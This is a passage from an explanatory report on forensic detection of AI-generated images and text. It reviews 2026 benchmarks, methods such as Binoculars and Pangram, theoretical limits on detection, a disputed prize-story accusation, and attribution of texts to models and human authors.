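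The strongest test of 2026 confirms the problem for images. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events, fact-checks and viral claims to collect 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated, and added 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. A person checked the evidence for every label, and they used no detector to select the images. They tested 24 tools: ten image detectors, six chatbot-like models specialised in forensics, and eight general-purpose AI models given only the picture and a question. The table shows seven of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes flagged and the share of photographs accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

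| Tool | Type | Fakes flagged | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose model | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| UniGenDet | Forensic model | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| B-Free | Image detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| PE-518 | Image detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| FakeVLM | Forensic model | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
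| PGC | Image detector | 15.5% | 14.6% | 50.5% |

PE-518 averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks but fell to 61% on this one. All the other image detectors also scored lower. At least three quarters of all the tools classified 222 of the 600 fakes as real, so checking a file with several tools often gives the same wrong answer. Combining two tools from different families caught some of the missed fakes, but in many pairs the extra false alarms cancelled the gain.

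The general-purpose models did better partly because they could draw on information about news events. Kimi rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign because the sign had survived the fire. When Yu and colleagues cropped out the surrounding post, these models caught fewer fakes. On 12 posts where the crop removed both an indication of AI generation and a caption describing the claim, their detection rate fell by 45 points. Image detectors generally improved slightly after cropping. An archivist should therefore not expect Gemini's 79% result to carry over to the uncle's photograph, because no model has information about one family's view of a small-town flood.

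The tools did worst on small edits. The benchmark pairs 20 edited images with their original photographs, and a tool gets a pair right only if it accepts the original and rejects the edit. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most tools accepted both images. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shop front, and someone submitted the edited picture as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 tools got that pair right.

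The benchmark may overstate how well the tools detect fakes, because it contains only fakes that somebody exposed. Its real photographs are mostly credited professional work, so the low false positive rates may not hold for old family pictures compressed by a chat app. The archivist could check this by sending 100 of the uncle's undoubtedly genuine photographs through the same app and running the detector on them. If it flags 15, a flag on the flood picture is much weaker evidence than the published rate suggests.

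### New generators

*WildAIGC-Bench* can't show how much a new generator affects detection, because nobody knows which program made many of its images. Zhang and colleagues made 726 images with each of two current models, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, and matched them with 726 real ones. The set includes receipts, web pages, documents and natural scenes. Four recent detectors that had averaged 94% to 97% on two older benchmarks scored 12 to 37 points lower on GPT Image2 and 14 to 24 points lower on Nano Banana2. The detector PGC flagged 80.6% of the real photographs of natural scenes as fake.

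The tests shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, recompressed it and blurred it slightly to imitate online sharing. Some of the loss is therefore due to this processing rather than the generators. *WildAIGC-Bench* gives some support for this, since PGC wrongly flagged only 14.6% of its photographs.

*SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures made with GPT and Banana models, gives cleaner evidence that detectors fail on unfamiliar generators. Detectors trained on figures from one generator did much worse on figures from the other. One detector, PatchFor, correctly identified 98% of the real figures and 95% of the GPT figures, but only 12% of the Banana figures.

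In January 2026, Young and colleagues at Microsoft speculated that good private detectors could reach roughly 95% on images and video from familiar generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Studies they cite found that deliberate attacks often push the share of deepfakes detected below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. In their own experiments, training a detector on such attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 2%, at least for the attacks they tried. They also warn that as a detector becomes more reliable, people trust it more, so its remaining misses do more harm.

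### Why a camera trace counts for more than a clean result

Suppose Gemini classifies the flood photograph as real. In the benchmark, it did so for 98.4% of photographs and 40% of fakes. That result is only about two and a half times as likely for a real picture as for a fake, which is a modest reason to believe the nephew. A result of "fake" would have been about 38 times as likely for a fake as for a real picture. A detector's failure to flag a picture is weak evidence that it is real, because the failure has many possible causes, including a new generator, a small edit or the loss of traces in a chat app.

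A match with the uncle's phone is positive evidence that light fell on that phone's sensor. On the Flickr test's figures, a match is about 40,000 times more likely for the right camera than for a wrong one, but that ratio covers only accidental matches. The main remaining question is whether someone photographed a screen or planted the pattern, which the archivist can investigate through the people and devices involved. A clean detector result gives her nothing specific to follow up.

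Better image generators make detectors miss more fakes, but they don't help a forger match the noise a particular phone leaves in its pictures if he has never had any of them. In that respect, an old, unprocessed file from a known camera may be easier to defend as authentic in 2046 than any file that a detector judged to be real in 2026.

### When the phone adds the detail

AI processing in phones weakens both kinds of test. In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon until its craters disappeared, displayed it on a monitor and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The phone's software added crater detail that was not on the screen. The sensor recorded light and the camera app saved the file, as with any photo, but the craters came from a model trained on other pictures of the moon.

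Software that adds invented detail to a picture may also reduce the noise that links the picture to its camera. It may leave marks that a detector can pick up, and the detector would then be right that AI changed the picture, even though it is a photograph, as the family says. Young and colleagues think it will be hard to separate cosmetic changes from those that alter a picture's meaning.

Test designers already have to decide whether AI editing counts as AI involvement. Yu and colleagues told the general-purpose models to count AI "enhancement" but not ordinary cropping or compression. That rule puts a blurred photograph of a real man, sharpened with an AI tool, in the same category as an invented scene, though a historian might want them classed separately. An examiner who reports "AI traces" should therefore say where in the picture they are. In the flood photograph, extra texture in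 the clouds hardly matters, but a town hall step that became visible only after the software sharpened the image does.

### Two views of the future

On 15 October 2026, the US federal committee considering a rule on deepfake evidence heard from a panel of experts. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, expects AI images to keep improving and doubts that there will ever be a scientific method for detecting them. She expects watermarks to improve too, but never to be foolproof. Devin Norder, who directs product management at Meta, said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output is quick and cheap to make.

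Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor and one of the founders of digital image forensics, was on the same panel. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, broadcast that month, he estimated that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. But his work rests on the idea that an examiner can still reach a conclusion by combining tests. In a 2025 TED talk, he showed how he examines a suspect picture's noise, vanishing points and shadows, none of which a viewer can judge at a glance.

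These views conflict less than they seem to. Norder's point is about the unaided eye, and Farid would presumably agree with it. Anderson is predicting how every future method will perform, which, as Brinsa says, is not a proof. Theorists have studied the limits of detection mainly for text. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since Anderson and Norder work on marking systems, which look more necessary if detection fails, and Farid co-founded GetReal Security, which sells detection.

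The benchmarks support Anderson on automated tools and circulating copies. A method that finds 60% of the fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed is a poor basis for a verdict, and the next generator may lower the figure again. But none of these benchmarks included the phone, a folder of its other pictures or a log of the electricity grid. Tests that use such evidence fail mostly because of chat apps, phone software and short recordings, and better generators don't make these problems worse. Examiners will probably lose the ability to judge a single picture from the internet well before they lose the ability to judge an original file whose owner will hand over the phone.

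## Detecting machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text has only the choice and order of the words to go on, because text has no equivalent of the sensor noise in a photograph. A letter would contain the same characters whether its sender typed it or pasted it from ChatGPT. But copying doesn't degrade text as it can an image. A chat app that shrinks a photograph destroys traces an examiner needs, but it passes on a message word for word. This may partly explain why the best text detectors of 2026 make far fewer mistakes than the best image detectors.

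Text detectors come in three kinds. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine writing. The newest are general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or Gemini, that are given the text and asked who wrote it.

### Predictability and the Binoculars ratio

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots mostly pick tokens that language models give a high probability, while people choose less likely ones more often. The simplest test runs a text through a language model and averages how surprising each token is, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

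This test confuses an unusual subject with a human writer. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a lighthouse keeper who breeds camels, many of the words will be improbable whoever writes it, and the story may pass as human. Binoculars, a method that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by dividing the surprise by the amount one would expect at that point in the text. It uses two similar language models, P and Q:

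1. Both models read the text, which has L tokens, x₁ to x_L. At each position i, P gives every token w in its vocabulary a probability pᵢ(w), and Q gives it a probability qᵢ(w).
2. The actual surprise is P's average over the tokens that are there: S = −(1/L) Σᵢ log pᵢ(xᵢ).
3. The expected surprise is what P's average would be if Q had chosen the tokens: E = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σ_w qᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w).
4. The score is B = S / E. A score below a fixed threshold counts as machine-written.

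Suppose the camel story has S = 2.7 and E = 3.6, while a dull letter that the uncle typed has S = 2.4 and E = 2.3. Judged by surprise alone, the letter looks more machine-written because its S is lower. But S/E is 0.75 for the story and 1.04 for the letter, so a threshold of 0.9 correctly flags only the story.

Binoculars needs no training examples, so it can't pick up irrelevant differences between two collections. But any test of predictability is unreliable on human texts that the models have seen in training. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence. An archivist would have the same trouble with a letter that quotes a hymn or a statute at length. According to *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), these methods also weaken as AI companies train their models to write more like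 people.

The other two kinds of detector have done better in recent comparisons. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested several methods on company blog posts. A small version of Binoculars scored 78.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that weighs performance on human and AI texts equally, while two classifiers trained on similar posts scored 100. The full-size Binoculars had scored 55.9 in an earlier study of fiction.

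### Classifiers trained on pairs

Pangram, a commercial detector, is the best-documented example of a trained classifier. Its makers started from about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave each of a sample of human documents a "synthetic mirror". For example, they asked a language model to write a title for a human essay and then to write an essay with that title. The two essays share a subject, so the subject can't give the machine away.
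2. They trained a neural network to tell the human documents from the mirrors.
3. They ran the network on the rest of the human documents and collected those it wrongly called AI.
4. They added these hard cases, with new mirrors of them, to the training data and trained the network again.

The last two steps do the most to reduce false accusations. Emi and Spero found that a network quickly learns to tell most pairs apart, then learns almost nothing from further ordinary examples. The human texts it still misclassifies are more useful for training.

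Later versions also estimate how much a machine has edited a text. Pangram used three commercial models to edit human texts according to 303 requests, such as "Make this more descriptive". It then trained the detector on 60,000 examples labelled with the amount of editing.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human document in 24,000, a miss rate of 0.34%, and an AUC of 0.9916. The three figures can't describe the same test, because a detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.9966. They presumably come from different collections of text, and a detector's false positive rate depends on the texts used to measure it.

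Researchers outside the company have found similarly few false alarms on old web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from a control period, before AI-written pages were common, and Pangram flagged two. A detector that anyone can download flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%.

Trained text classifiers, like image detectors, do worse on material unlike their training data. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, attributes this to overfitting to features of a particular dataset. An investigator should therefore ask whether a detector's makers tested it on text similar to the letter or report she is examining.

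### Asking a general model

For years, researchers found that chatbots were poor judges of who wrote a text, but the best models have improved quickly. Desai and colleagues tested models on the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from August 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, averaged over four kinds of document. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%.

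The model receives one document and no tools, and must judge separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. It must list its main observations with a quotation for each, say how strongly each points to a person or a machine, and explain how it weighs them. It then estimates the AI's share of the ideas and of the prose, each from 0 to 1.

This structure matters most for judging where the ideas came from. When Desai and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol only a bare question, it wrongly attributed the ideas to a machine in 22.9% of the texts whose ideas came from people. Most of these mistakes were on texts in AI prose. With the full instructions, that figure fell to 2.2%, while accuracy on prose rose only from 88.3% to 89.8%. An archivist who types "Did AI write this?" into a chatbot is therefore not repeating the test that produced the good results, and the difference matters especially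 if she wants to know whether the uncle's arguments were his own.

General models also cost less. At standard prices, judging 1,000 documents costs about $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. General models give written reasons too, which a reader can check against the text, although a plausible reason may not be what produced the verdict.

### The results on 36,427 documents

For the main test, Desai and colleagues combined 24 public benchmarks of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing, which left 36,427 documents after exclusions. People wrote 11,689 of these on their own, and AI wrote 16,149. For another 8,539, a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote the prose. For the remaining 50, AI supplied the ideas and a person wrote the prose. The table gives some of the results for prose. Its last column covers only the 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted were written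 by people.

| Detector | Fully AI texts flagged | Human ideas in AI prose flagged | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| ProseLens (trained classifier) | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

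Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 human texts, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Even with no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.03%, so the test can't rank the best detectors. The sample was also unusually clean, because the researchers had removed web pages with suspect passages and all texts in other languages, and a box of donated papers will be messier. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found nearly as many AI texts as ProseLens but wrongly flagged about 200 human texts.

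All the detectors did worse when a person supplied the ideas and a machine wrote or revised the prose. Part of the drop comes from the labels. The benchmarks count a human text as AI prose if it has passed through a model at all, and the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words. A detector that calls such a text human is arguably right. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on this group.

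The uncle's letter about pumps may well belong to this group, if he told ChatGPT what he wanted to say. Archival tests could not reveal that a chatbot wrote it. A good detector probably would, but it would identify only the source of the wording, and the council presumably cared more about the uncle's opinion of its pumps.

AI-generated ideas in human-written prose are rarer in the data and harder to recognise. The three general models at the top of the table correctly judged the prose human in 96% to 100% of the 50 cases, but recognised the ideas as AI-generated in only 62% to 72%. If someone asks a chatbot for an argument and writes it up in their own words, a test of the prose will usually, and correctly, judge it human.

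### Texts published after the models' release

Because the benchmarks were public, many of the texts could have been in the models' training data, perhaps with their labels. Desai and colleagues checked for this with 1,000 US news articles and op-eds published on 10 and 11 November 2026. Nobody knew for certain which articles were AI-written, so the researchers compared the models' classifications with those of Pangram 4.1, which classified 188 articles as AI-written and 812 as human-written.

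Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on 97.6% of the articles, Gemini 4 Carbon on 95.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 92.9%. These figures are inflated because most of the articles were easy to classify. Of the 188 articles that Pangram flagged, Carbon flagged 78% and Opus 77%. Of the articles that Pangram classified as human, Opus flagged 3.4% and Carbon flagged 0.5%, compared with Carbon's 0.01% in the main test. These could be false alarms or AI articles that Pangram missed, perhaps from newer models.

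This check is good evidence that the models didn't simply memorize the answers, but much weaker evidence about accuracy on current news, because the study used one detector's results as the standard for judging the others. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, which contributed credits to the study.

The researchers ran a smaller check with more reliable labels on 200 stories that appeared after Opus 5.5 and Sol were trained, including 50 human stories from 20 publications and others written by the two models. Opus classified the prose correctly in 98.7% of the stories and Sol in 96.5%, at most 1.6 points below their results on the older fiction.

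### The impossibility argument

Theorists have argued since 2023 that detection must eventually fail, because language models learn to imitate human text. If the imitation were perfect, no detector could do better than guessing. They measure the gap between human and machine text with the total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text belongs to the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if people and machines write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

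The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.5 and the detector may wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 51% of machine texts.

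Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a limit on the AUC in 2023. On a graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate, the best conceivable detector starts at a sensitivity of TV and rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1. The AUC is the area under this line. The area missing above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

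For TV = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even the best possible detector would then rate a random human text as more suspicious than a random machine text at least one time in eight. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, states the limit as a minimum error rate of ½(1 − TV) when half the texts come from machines, which is 25% in this example. Ganie also proposes, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that greater certainty about the author makes the text less natural. The error formula is standard mathematics, but Ganie doesn't derive the proposed principle.

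### Longer samples

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied, also in 2023, that the limit applies to one sample of a given length. More text from the same source increases the distance, unless it was exactly zero. Suppose, for example, that a habit of style appears on 75% of machine-written pages and 25% of human ones, so that TV is 0.5 for a single page. An examiner who judges one page by this habit is wrong 25% of the time. If she has several independent pages by the same writer and goes by the majority, her error rate falls to 16% with three pages, 3.4% with 11 and 0.6% with 21.

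Pooling pages requires them to be independent and from the same source, and pages in real documents often aren't. A chatbot's 21 pages on one subject resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate pages would. A long report may also mix human and machine chapters. The archivist can't pool all 400 of the uncle's letters, since he wrote some and a chatbot wrote the rest. She can, however, pool letters that she has other grounds to group together, such as a run sent to the same official in the same month.

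### Have machines converged on human writing?

A language model first learns by reducing the gap between its predictions and human text, so Ganie argues that the purpose of training is to make machine text converge with human text. This argument applies only to the first stage of training. Companies then train their chatbots to answer helpfully and consistently, and nothing in that stage rewards them for reproducing the full variety of human prose.

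The 2026 results suggest that this variety is largely missing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97.3% of fully AI texts and 0.01% of human ones, so the distance between those two collections must be about 0.97 or more. Madler's study of blog posts suggests where this distance comes from. It had five AI models write a post from the same brief as each of 2,250 human posts. A classifier that used only the posts' structure, such as whether a post announced its plan at the start or restated its thesis at the end, scored 97.0 on macro-F1. The AI posts clustered around a few common structures, and the most unusual 1% of posts included 146 human posts and two AI ones.

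The results are much weaker evidence about what models can do when someone asks them to write differently. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on human writing, AI writing from a short prompt, and AI writing that imitated a particular author. The detectors rarely flagged the human writing but sometimes missed the imitations. The archivist faces this harder problem, because the nephew gave his chatbot twenty of the uncle's letters to copy. The results also don't show that future models' writing will stay distinguishable from human writing. For now, on ordinary AI prose, the tested detectors are far from the limit set by the theory.

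The distance of 0.97 also needs careful interpretation because it includes every difference between the two collections, and one of those may be age.

### When a detector may have learned the period

To train or test a detector, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote, and the safest are those from before chatbots. Pangram's first training set contained no human document later than 2021. The machine texts in such a collection are all newer, so a detector could score well by learning to recognise recent writing from its new words, changed punctuation habits or references to recent events. Mirrors, which are machine texts on the same subjects as the human ones, reduce this danger but don't remove it, since a model from 2026 may write about a 2014 subject as someone would in 2026.

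A detector that recognises old prose rather than machine prose would wrongly flag people who write in a current style and might miss machine text that imitates an older one. It would also pass most of the usual tests. Pangram flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, a result one would expect whether it recognises machine prose or old prose.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the years mentioned in a document affect models' verdicts on whether its prose and ideas came from a human or an AI. They changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents and asked the models again. Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than when the researchers ran the same text twice. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to AI, compared with eight when the text was unchanged.

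The best models therefore don't rely on printed years, although Opus sometimes cites them in its reasons. But changing "2014" to "2026" leaves other signs of the period, including prices, job titles, brands and turns of phrase. Madler looked for these subtler traces and found that the structure of a human blog post predicted its period of publication no better than chance. That is encouraging, but only 187 of the 1,809 posts were in the smaller of the two periods. The posts also all came from between 2008 and 2022, so the result can't show whether people have begun to write differently since chatbots became common, perhaps by picking up their habits.

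A large collection of human texts written since 2023, with drafts or witnesses to confirm their authorship, would settle the matter. The October 2026 stories are a small start. Until more such texts are available, a false positive rate measured on older texts is best applied only to older texts.

This limitation matters for archives because an archivist needs a detector for letters from the years of chatbots, which are the least well tested. If a dated copy shows that a letter existed in 2014, she doesn't need one. Before she relies on a flag for one of the uncle's letters from 2024, she should run the same detector on recent letters that he certainly wrote, such as any that survive in his handwriting. The letters on the 2021 backup are a weaker control because they show only how the detector handles his style before chatbots.

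### Short, translated, scanned and reworded texts

Short texts, such as a 30-word email, are hard to classify because they give a detector very few word choices to examine. The documents in the test by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, and Emi and Spero excluded AI texts under 50 words from their benchmark. The error rates above therefore don't apply to photo captions or text messages.

Results in other languages vary. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in a multilingual test, while the open detector caught 36%. In 2024, Emi and Spero reported accuracies of 98% or more in seven languages, on texts that the company had generated for the test. Desai and colleagues left texts in other languages out of their count of false alarms because they suspected that some of the supposedly human ones involved machine translation.

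Pangram found that an earlier version, 3.3, was slightly more likely than its predecessor to flag human writing that had passed through Google Translate. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations. The Polish woman who had Claude translate her letter therefore can't expect a reliable answer from the detector. In the same documentation, Pangram excludes reference lists and warns about errors in text extracted from PDFs, so an archivist with a scanned letter should correct the transcription before testing it.

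*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* also uses informal trials of Pangram to question whether a detector's output can show where a text came from regardless of context. A few trials can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason to submit a whole document where possible and to be cautious about a label on a single paragraph.

Rewording used to defeat most detectors. DetectGPT, an early detector based on predictability, caught 70.3% of AI texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% after, at a false positive rate of 1%. Newer tools hold up better. The Decoder (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught the AI part of 98.83% of texts from 13 programs that disguise machine writing, though the figure comes from Pangram's maker and covers programs the company knew about. Madler had each AI model reword its own posts, which left only about a quarter of the original 13-word sequences intact. The classifier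 that looked at structure mistook 18 of 1,450 reworded posts for human writing, up from nine before rewording. Rewording changes phrases more easily than it changes the order of an argument, so a detector that uses both is harder to evade. This may not hold when a person thoroughly rewrites a machine's draft, since the prose is then partly their own.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

A public accusation in 2026 tested how far people can rely on a detector's verdict. Readers and judges for the Commonwealth Foundation's annual short story prize chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries over several rounds, according to The Free Press. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, and the literary magazine Granta published it.

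On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, posted that it looked as though "a 100% AI generated story" had won. His post spread the accusation widely (Global Voices, 2026). The Independent then ran the story through Pangram, which also classified it as AI-generated. The signs listed included certain words and a description built from three parallel items, according to a copy of the article on Newswav. Granta, which had no part in choosing the winners, asked Claude and received the answer that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

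The Foundation instead talked to all the regional winners about how they had worked, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, announced the outcome on 22 June, and Brittle Paper (2026) reports that the review cleared every regional winner of wrongdoing. Nazir then won the overall prize, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*.

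The verdicts against Nazir were weaker evidence than their number suggests. Running a story through Pangram again only repeats the same measurement. Claude was a separate system, but it may have reacted to the same features. Desai and colleagues compared the explanations of three general models and found that they largely cited the same evidence about a text's prose. Several detectors could therefore make the same mistake about a writer who likes groups of three. Different classifiers also don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had flagged through its competitor GPTZero, which classified 108 of them as human.

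People also mocked Granta for asking a chatbot at all. Desai and colleagues think the magazine was only a few months early, since by the autumn the best general models matched Pangram. They are right about average accuracy, but a better model could still have judged only the finished story. Nazir's drafts and notes could show how he wrote it, and the Foundation could see them because he was available to provide them.

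## Identifying the model or person that made an item

A person's drafts can show how they wrote a story, but most items come without a cooperative author, so an investigator has to work back from the item to its maker. Identifying which model made an item is harder than detecting that a machine made it. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes a classifier for pictures made with DALL·E 3, the company's image model at the time. It flagged about 98% of DALL·E 3 pictures and under 0.5% of pictures that no AI had made, but it also flagged 5% to 10% of pictures from other AI models. In a folder with 100 DALL·E 3 pictures and 1,000 from other generators, between a third and half of the flagged pictures would have come from the other generators.

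Detection has two possible answers, while attribution has an open-ended list of possible sources. New models appear constantly, so the real source may be one the investigator has never tested. Many models were also trained on other models' output and resemble them.

### Which lab's model wrote a text

Desai and colleagues tested how well AI models could identify which model wrote a text. They collected 75 texts from each of 34 models, which 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026: 25 short stories, 25 news articles on the subjects of real articles from October 2026, and 25 op-eds written from a brief. Five AI models then read each text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and tried to name the developer, the model family and the exact version. The table gives the share they got right. In it, "the big three" are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

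| Model doing the naming | Right lab, all texts | Right lab, big three | Right lab, other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

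Opus named the right lab for 98% of the texts from the big three, but it was probably right much less often when it named one of those labs. The averages imply that 13 of the 34 models came from the big three. Opus therefore named the right lab for about 950 of their texts, and the wrong lab for about 1,260 texts from the other eight labs. If nearly all those wrong answers named Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, fewer than half of its answers naming one of the three were correct. Such answers would be more likely to be correct for a box of real letters, because most people presumably use the best-known chatbots.

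Some clues are typographic. According to the models' output, GPT uses curly quotation marks and drops the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. The output also described GPT as hedging its claims, Claude as dryly witty, and Gemini as prone to clichés and invented sources. An investigator should discount the typographic clues in a letter that has been through a word processor, which may change the quotation marks automatically. A forger can also change any of the typographic clues in seconds.

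### When one model learns from another

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can pass on the other model's style. Fable, Opus and Argon attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and by GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Moonshot's earlier models were easier to recognise. Fable named the right lab for 93% of Kimi K2.5 texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6 texts. Anthropic has accused both labs of distilling Claude.

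Some other models write like GPT. The three models attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Elon Musk has testified that xAI, which makes Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. According to a US government advisory, Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

An answer of "Claude" could also mean that the detector didn't recognise the writer and guessed a well-known one. Desai and colleagues checked the detectors' explanations for signs of this. For most open-weight models that the detectors took for Claude, the explanations cited few of Claude's characteristic traits, which suggests guessing. But for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors cited the same dry wit as in Claude's own texts. A separate statistical comparison of style also found a shift towards Claude.

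This is good evidence that Kimi K3 writes like Claude. It fits the accusations but can't prove them, because a lab that trains on recent web pages will absorb some of Claude's style from text that other people generated and posted. The cause hardly matters to an investigator. If a 2026 letter is written in Claude's style, the investigator can conclude only that it came from Claude or a model that writes like it. A watermark check may separate the two, since a long, unedited text from a current Claude model should carry Anthropic's mark.

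### Does attribution improve with time?

The detectors named the exact model much more often when that model had been public for longer. Opus named it for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable named it for 64% of the texts from the three older models and for one of the 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. The detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

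A likely reason is that detectors learn a model's habits from the web, where its output and people's comments on it accumulate over months. If so, an archivist who can't name the model behind a 2026 letter should keep the letter and try again in 2028. Fable was released less than two months after Opus and did better on both the older models and the smaller labs, which fits this explanation. But Fable is also a generally stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. The sample also includes only three older models, which may have had more distinctive styles, since several studies find that AI writing is becoming more uniform.

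Other changes will make attribution harder. The list of possible sources grows every month, and when a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can generate new samples to compare with a disputed text. Libraries could help by saving dated samples from current models, with the prompts and settings. Running each new generation of detectors on the 2026 texts for several years would be a good test of whether attribution improves.

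A firm date also shortens the list of possible models. The uncle's letter about pumps reached the council in 2024, so no model released after that year could have written it. Desai and colleagues gave no candidate list in their test on models, but giving one in their test on human authors, described below, raised accuracy from 55% to 76%. A list of the models available in 2024 might help in the same way.

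### Naming a human author

The same study asked AI models to name the people who wrote human texts. One test used 15,136 peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote which. Given one review at a time, Fable named the right reviewer, out of 3,342, for 55% of the reviews. Opus did so for 49% and DeepSeek for 5%. On recent Reddit comments, Fable found the username 31% of the time, and 69% of the time for people with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year.

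These models identify people whose writing appeared often in their training data. Opus named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Content helps identify an author, as does style. On public reviews in which the reviewer cited their own work, Fable was right 80% of the time, compared with 17% for other reviews. Its confidence also helps show which answers are reliable. On public texts, when it gave an answer a probability of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

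When a model names an item's supposed author, that is useful but far from decisive evidence that a person wrote it. If a museum receives an unpublished story, supposedly by a famous novelist, and Fable names her without any hint, the story could be genuine or a good imitation. Desai and colleagues had Opus write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked Opus who had written them. For the 166 users it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two fakes to the target in 74 cases. Under those conditions, a match is at most about four and a half times as likely for a real comment as for a fake.

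The uncle published nothing, so no model will recognise him. The archivist can compare a disputed letter with letters he certainly wrote, for example with Delta, a method that the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002:

1. Choose n very common words, such as "the", "and" and "of", and measure how often each text uses them.
2. Convert each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average of the whole comparison group.
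3. For each candidate C, average the absolute differences from the disputed text D: Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(C)|. The candidate with the lowest Δ is the closest in style.

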